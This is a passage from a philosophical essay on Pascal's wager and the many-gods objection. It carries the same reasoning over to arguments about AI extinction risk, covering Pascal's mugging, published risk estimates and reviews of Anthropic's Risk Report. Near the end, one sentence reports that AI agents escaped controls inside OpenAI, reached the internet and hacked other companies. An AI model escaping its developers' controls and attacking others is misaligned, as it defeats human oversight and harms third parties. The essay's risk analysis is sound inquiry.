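Oppy concludes that Pascal must have meant the weaker claim that no purely theoretical argument should persuade people who are not already theists. Such people bring their own credences to the wager, so its success depends on what reasonable atheists and agnostics believe. Oppy expects them to hold at least one of three views: that God's existence has at most an infinitesimal probability, that God might reward everyone, or that other gods deserve as much attention. One of his examples is a god who rewards only people whose favorite number is 17. The objection works even if nobody takes this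 god seriously, because Oppy claims that unbelievers take the Christian God no more seriously, or not much more.

He offers no evidence about what unbelievers think, and many agnostics would surely consider Christianity far more probable than the god of 17. This difference matters a great deal if probability can break ties, though not as long as any positive real credence produces a tie.

In an endnote, Oppy concedes part of Holcomb's charge. His 1991 paper, he agrees, tended somewhat toward a "logicist" criticism of the reasonableness of belief in God, which he now considers mistaken. He still criticizes the wager as an argument meant to change the minds of atheists and agnostics, since what they reasonably believe is a separate question from what theists should believe. This brings him closer to Rescher, because both now judge the wager by its effect on a particular audience, though they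 disagree about what that audience can reasonably think.

### The Perverse God and other ties

The 1996 paper also describes a simpler rival than the numbered gods, the Perverse God, who gives an infinite reward to all and only those who believe in no god. Let B be the loss from believing in God and C the loss from believing in the Perverse God. The first four columns of figures are Oppy's, and the last two follow from them if p, q and r are all positive real numbers.

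| | God alone exists (p) | Perverse God alone exists (q) | Both exist (r) | Neither exists | Expected utility | Chance of infinite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God alone | ∞ | −B | −B | −B | ∞ | p |
| Believe in the Perverse God alone | −C | −C | −C | −C | −C | 0 |
| Believe in both | ∞ | −(B + C) | ∞ | −(B + C) | ∞ | p + r |
| Believe in neither | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | q + r |

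The only choice that expected utility rules out is believing in the Perverse God alone. The other three tie.

Actions can tie in expected utility even without a second god. Duff and Hájek's coin-tossing strategy, described earlier, is one of many mixed strategies, which leave it to chance whether a person bets on God. Hájek notes that a die or a lottery ticket would work as well as a coin. If q is now the chance of ending up betting on God, the expected utility is (q × ∞) + ((1 − q) × a finite number), which is infinite for every positive real q. Someone who ignores the wager and goes for a beer still has some chance of converting later, and so does a devil worshipper. Every action therefore has infinite expected utility, and the wager gives no reason to prefer one over another.

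Bradley Monton replied in 2011 that a person whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss again. Someone who keeps tossing will almost certainly get heads eventually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Robertson, who imagined rolling a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die and so on, betting on God only if a chosen number comes up. The chance of success falls so quickly that even an endless series of rolls leads to a bet on God only half the time.

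A more direct repair is Schlesinger's rule of breaking such ties by choosing the option most likely to win. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, cite a supporting example from Jackson and Rogers. Anyone offered a 0.9 chance or a 0.1 chance of the same infinite prize would take the 0.9 chance, although the expected utilities are equal. The rule also excludes mixed strategies, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on God, because betting on God outright gives a better chance of salvation.

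Oppy objects that the rule is not part of standard decision theory. He thinks infinite utilities should be kept out of decision theory altogether because they cause paradoxes elsewhere. But his own table shows that the rule would not necessarily help Pascal even if we accepted it. Suppose p is 0.1, q is 0.02 and r is 0.001. Believing in God alone then has a 0.1 chance of the infinite reward, believing in both gods has a 0.101 chance, and unbelief has a 0.021 chance. Under the rule, the bettor should therefore believe in both gods. This result depends on Oppy's odd assumption that God does not reward people who believe in him alone if the Perverse God also exists. Without that assumption, believing in God alone and believing in both gods tie at 0.101, and both beat unbelief as long as p is greater than q. The bettor then needs grounds for thinking that p is greater than q, but someone whose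 reason is utterly impotent cannot make that kind of judgment.

Another repair is to replace ∞ with a prize that shrinks when multiplied by a probability, such as a surreal number or a huge finite one. Half of such a prize is less than the whole, so the mixed strategies no longer tie with betting outright. Hájek shows that this makes the argument valid but creates a theological problem. Adding 1 to any of these prizes makes it larger, so salvation is no longer the best possible thing, whereas Pascal held that adding one to infinity adds nothing. Hájek and Jackson report Rota's reply that salvation may be the best thing human nature allows, even if we can imagine a greater good.

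### Duncan's verdict

Duncan (2018) thinks the usual version of the many-gods objection fails because it treats any positive credence in a god who favors skeptics as enough to defeat the wager. He compares two lottery tickets for an infinite prize, decided by drawing one marble from an urn that holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One ticket wins if the marble is black, and the other wins if it is white. Calling the tickets equally good would be absurd, so probabilities must matter, and the mere possibility of a far-fetched god does not offset the case for betting on a likelier one.

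He then defends a more modest objection. Let L be an arbitrarily large finite value for salvation, and let D stand for the expected worldly advantage of unbelief. Christianity is the better bet only if

(credence in a god who saves only Christians) − (credence in a god who saves only skeptics) > D/L

Since L is enormous, the right-hand side is almost zero, and the question is which god is more probable. Duncan thinks scripture gives the first god only a very weak advantage. He also argues that a morally perfect being would not deny people salvation for innocent beliefs, so each god's probability is a small fraction of 1%. But the wager assumes that the evidence for God is insufficient. A god who rewards people for respecting that lack of evidence is at least rewarding a virtue, so Duncan finds him a little less implausible morally. He concludes that nobody can responsibly say which god is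 more likely, and that the wager is therefore indeterminate.

This is close to Oppy's central charge, since Duncan also thinks that the wager combines beliefs that fit badly together. Giving real weight to a god who saves only Christians makes sense if that god has provided good evidence for Christianity, but people need the wager only if he has not. Duncan's argument does not depend on reason being powerless, so it also applies to the moderate skeptic, to whom Oppy's 1991 charge did not apply. The argument is weakest on scripture, because Duncan lists reasons for distrusting the New Testament but does not argue for them at length. A reader who finds the Gospels even slightly better evidence than Duncan does could still judge the Christian god more probable, and with a prize as large as L, a slight difference would be enough to favor wagering on him.

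## What the dispute shows about wager arguments for AI risk

Rescher's book and Oppy's papers are about God. Others later compared the wager to arguments about AI risk, usually to criticize those arguments. Critics say that someone who wants to slow AI development because it might kill everyone is reasoning like Pascal, treating the loss as so large that its probability doesn't matter. This objection is fair to one argument for worrying about AI but not to another, and people often confuse the two.

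### Pascal's mugging

The critics are usually thinking of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of a vast but finite payoff dominates an expected-utility calculation, rather than of an infinite loss. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

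The stranger is almost certainly lying. Suppose the chance that he's telling the truth is a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying that chance by 3^^^^3 deaths still gives roughly 3^^^^3 expected deaths, so by a plain expected-utility calculation you should pay.

Yudkowsky worried more about an AI that decides only by multiplying probabilities by stakes than about muggers. Under some formal theories of reasoning, a hypothesis becomes less probable as the computer program needed to describe it gets longer. But a few extra symbols can increase the number of victims far faster than they reduce the probability. The AI would therefore pay a mugger whom a person would dismiss.

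The many-gods objection is weaker against Pascal's mugging, where the promised reward is finite, than against Pascal's wager. Infinite rewards have the same expected value whatever their nonzero probabilities, but equal finite rewards for opposite choices cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. If they don't, Yudkowsky noted, the tiny difference determines which choice has the higher expected value.

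*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers, as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal values the 10 livres in it at one happy day. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

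The flaw may be the premise that every promise of happy days is equally probable. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would return ten times his money, and a much lower chance that he would return 2,000 times as much. He stops making that adjustment once the mugger offers happy days instead of money. If he lowered the probability to one in 100,000 quadrillion for the final offer, the expected gain would be a hundredth of a day and he could keep his wallet.

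Oppy noted that a person can give up a premise instead of accepting a strange conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than give five dollars to a Pascal's mugger.

### What the accusation gets right

Applied to AI, the mugger's reasoning is that preventing extinction deserves priority *however small* the probability of an AI catastrophe, because the future could hold so many people. A different argument is that the probability is substantial, and that a substantial chance of everyone dying justifies a lot of effort. Unlike the first argument, this one doesn't have the form of the wager, because it depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

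Some people reason like the mugger. Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, complains about "very silly people" who think a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping septillions of future beings outweighs everything else. A one-in-a-sextillion chance of saving one septillion lives saves 1,000 lives in expectation, since a septillion is a thousand sextillions. Brennan thinks it equally silly to dismiss all work on extinction because this argument is bad.

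The usual reply to the accusation is Yudkowsky's (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. His examples were cryonics (preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them) and the possibility that physics allows an endless future. People hear that the payoff is large and remember that Pascal's argument works even at tiny probabilities. They conclude that the probability must be tiny, which doesn't follow. Yudkowsky thought the wager's real flaw was that its payoff has a tiny probability and opposite payoffs are equally improbable.

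Yudkowsky applied the point to AI in 2013, in comments titled *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. The thread was about a recorded talk in which the speaker multiplied four guesses: an 80% chance that AI eventually arrives, an 80% chance that it kills us without safeguards, a 40% chance that people manage the safeguards, and a 30% chance that they manage them because of current work. The product is 7.7%, which the speaker gave as 7%. Yudkowsky did not endorse the figure, but said that sane people act on 7% chances of large payoffs whenever they start an internet company.

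The title in capitals does not describe Pascal's argument quite accurately. Pascal began with even chances, as another commenter pointed out. His argument is a wager because its conclusion holds however small the probability becomes. A better test of whether an argument for AI risk is a wager is therefore to ask whether its advocate would change their mind if the chance of catastrophe turned out to be one in a trillion.

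Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk if it relied on a probability no higher than 1 in 2,000. Yet he wrote that reducing existential risk beats all other philanthropy because of "the value of future galaxies", and with a prize that large, a plain expected-value calculation would favor the work at lower probabilities too. His answer was that anyone facing such poor odds should find or start a project with better ones. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, puts the cutoff nearer 1 in 10,000, but expected utility theory doesn't supply either number.

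### Where else the tiny number could be

A critic can accept a 10% chance of extinction and still find a tiny probability elsewhere in the argument. One commenter on Brennan's post, who works in AI safety, suggests that it is the chance that a typical person will affect the outcome. Yudkowsky had already answered that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each added dollar gets a very small share of the credit. He considers the reasoning Pascalian only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of success and people use the large payoff to shut down discussion.

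*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about voting. The chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With more than 10 million voters, this chance is below one in a million. Voting can still be worthwhile because the benefit of a better government goes to the whole population.

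But the voter's one-in-a-million estimate comes from counting voters and reading polls, and a donor to AI safety has nothing comparable. The 2013 commenter objected that the 7% figure required a donor to be 30% confident that humanity would survive with the chosen organization and die without it. This is a good objection to the evidence for the number rather than to its size.

According to a reply to Brennan on the Effective Altruism Forum, the tiny probability is that the future will contain septillions of people, and a high risk of extinction makes the comparison with Pascal more apt by lowering that probability further. The point about extinction is only partly right. The benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe depends on how likely a vast future is *if we survive AI*. Extinction risk lowers that likelihood if the danger keeps returning, but not if it comes only once, however severe it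 is.

The case for caution doesn't depend on those septillions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, about a thousandth of the people alive now. His arithmetic is right, but it should persuade only people who think that mathematicians, whose help he is discussing, could reduce the risk by that much.

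### How likely people think it is

Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. Brennan's own guess is about 1%. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of more than 10% in the next ten years. Gowers, who is very uncertain himself, writes that a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme view in some circles.

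None of these numbers is Pascalian, but they are personal judgments from an unrepresentative group. As Brennan points out, people who study the evidence and expect extinction take jobs trying to prevent it, while those who don't expect it do other work. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observes that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

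Anthropic argued from evidence instead of a wager in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It broke the question of whether its models might cause a catastrophe into separate claims, such as that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and listed ways those claims could be wrong. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing.

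The review was fairly lightweight and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more internal data, reached a similar verdict on the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. It found that the risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

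These verdicts do not contradict Irving's 50%, which concerns future systems smarter than people. The verdicts matter for the comparison with Pascal because new evidence about the models could raise or lower them, and because they would be the same whether a catastrophe killed a thousand people or eight billion.

### Losses on both sides

The many-gods objection has a counterpart here, because halting AI could also lead to disaster. Suppose that a halt costs c = 10 units, averts a loss V = 1000 with probability p, and causes an equal loss with probability q, perhaps because an AI would have stopped a pandemic that nothing else could stop. The value of halting is then

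(p − q)V − c

The numbers below are invented.

| p | q | V | Value of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,000 | −10 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 1,000 | −5 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 1,000,000 | 4,990 |
| 0.045 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | −5,010 |

The chance of catastrophe is 5% in each of the first four rows, but a halt is justified in only two of them. Halting is worthwhile when p − q exceeds c/V, which has the same form as Duncan's condition for betting on Christianity. Raising the stakes lowers that threshold toward zero, so in the last two rows a swap of half a percentage point turns an enormous gain into an enormous loss. Larger stakes therefore require better evidence about which probability is higher, whereas Pascal hoped that the size of the prize would let him do without evidence.

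Such evidence is easier to imagine for AI than for gods. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. That is some reason to raise p, although escaping a company's controls is far from killing everyone. Nobody has ever had comparable evidence about a god who rewards only unbelievers.

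### When nobody knows the probability

Oppy objected that a person who thinks reason can decide nothing about God cannot assign a value to p, the probability that God exists. The same objection applies to anyone who calls the probability of an AI catastrophe unknowable and then relies on a figure of 10%, and to skeptics who call that figure meaningless and then treat the probability as negligible.

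Most people who stress the uncertainty make a weaker claim. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent", says there are no settled methods for measuring the danger, and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. A person can agree with all of this and still have a rough range for the risk in mind.

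A range for p is enough to decide on a halt if it lies entirely above or entirely below the threshold. With q = 0.01, c = 10 and V = 1000, a halt is worthwhile if p is above 0.02. Someone who knows only that p is between 0.03 and 0.5 can therefore choose, but someone whose range is 0.001 to 0.5 cannot. Rescher's bettor did not have this problem, because his threshold was zero.

Brennan also cites the optimizer's curse. The option that looks best probably looks that way partly because of errors in its favor, and those errors can be larger when the estimate is more speculative. This applies both to a halt and to racing ahead.

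### Which possibilities to count

A defender of either policy could follow Rescher and answer that decision-makers are entitled to consider only real possibilities, the ones they responsibly take seriously, since no government can weigh every disaster someone might invent.

Leaving out unlikely rival possibilities is easier to defend for AI than for God, because Rescher's man of the world had to rule out rival gods completely. With V = 1000, a one-in-a-million chance of an opposite loss changes the value of a halt by only 0.001, so an official can leave it out while admitting that it is possible. With V at a billion, the same chance changes the value by 1,000 units, and the official has to include it. An advocate who relies on septillions of future people therefore cannot dismiss Brennan's suggestion that human extinction might lead to the evolution of blissfully happy and virtuous crabs.

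Besides small stakes, a requirement for evidence could justify the limit. A possibility deserves consideration if there is evidence for it apart from the size of its payoff, and that requires someone to say what would happen. Benthall treats risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He complains that people who warn of extinction describe a huge exposure but name the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague to assess. This is a fair criticism of much public argument, but less so of Anthropic's report, which describes specific pathways to catastrophe.

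The standard for taking a possibility seriously also has to be the same for the risks of AI and the risks of delaying it. Saka accused Rescher's Parisians of prejudice for ignoring religions they knew about. An official who ignores human extinction from AI because it sounds like science fiction is open to the same charge, as is one who demands documented incidents before counting loss of control as a risk but accepts a plausible story about cures lost to delay.
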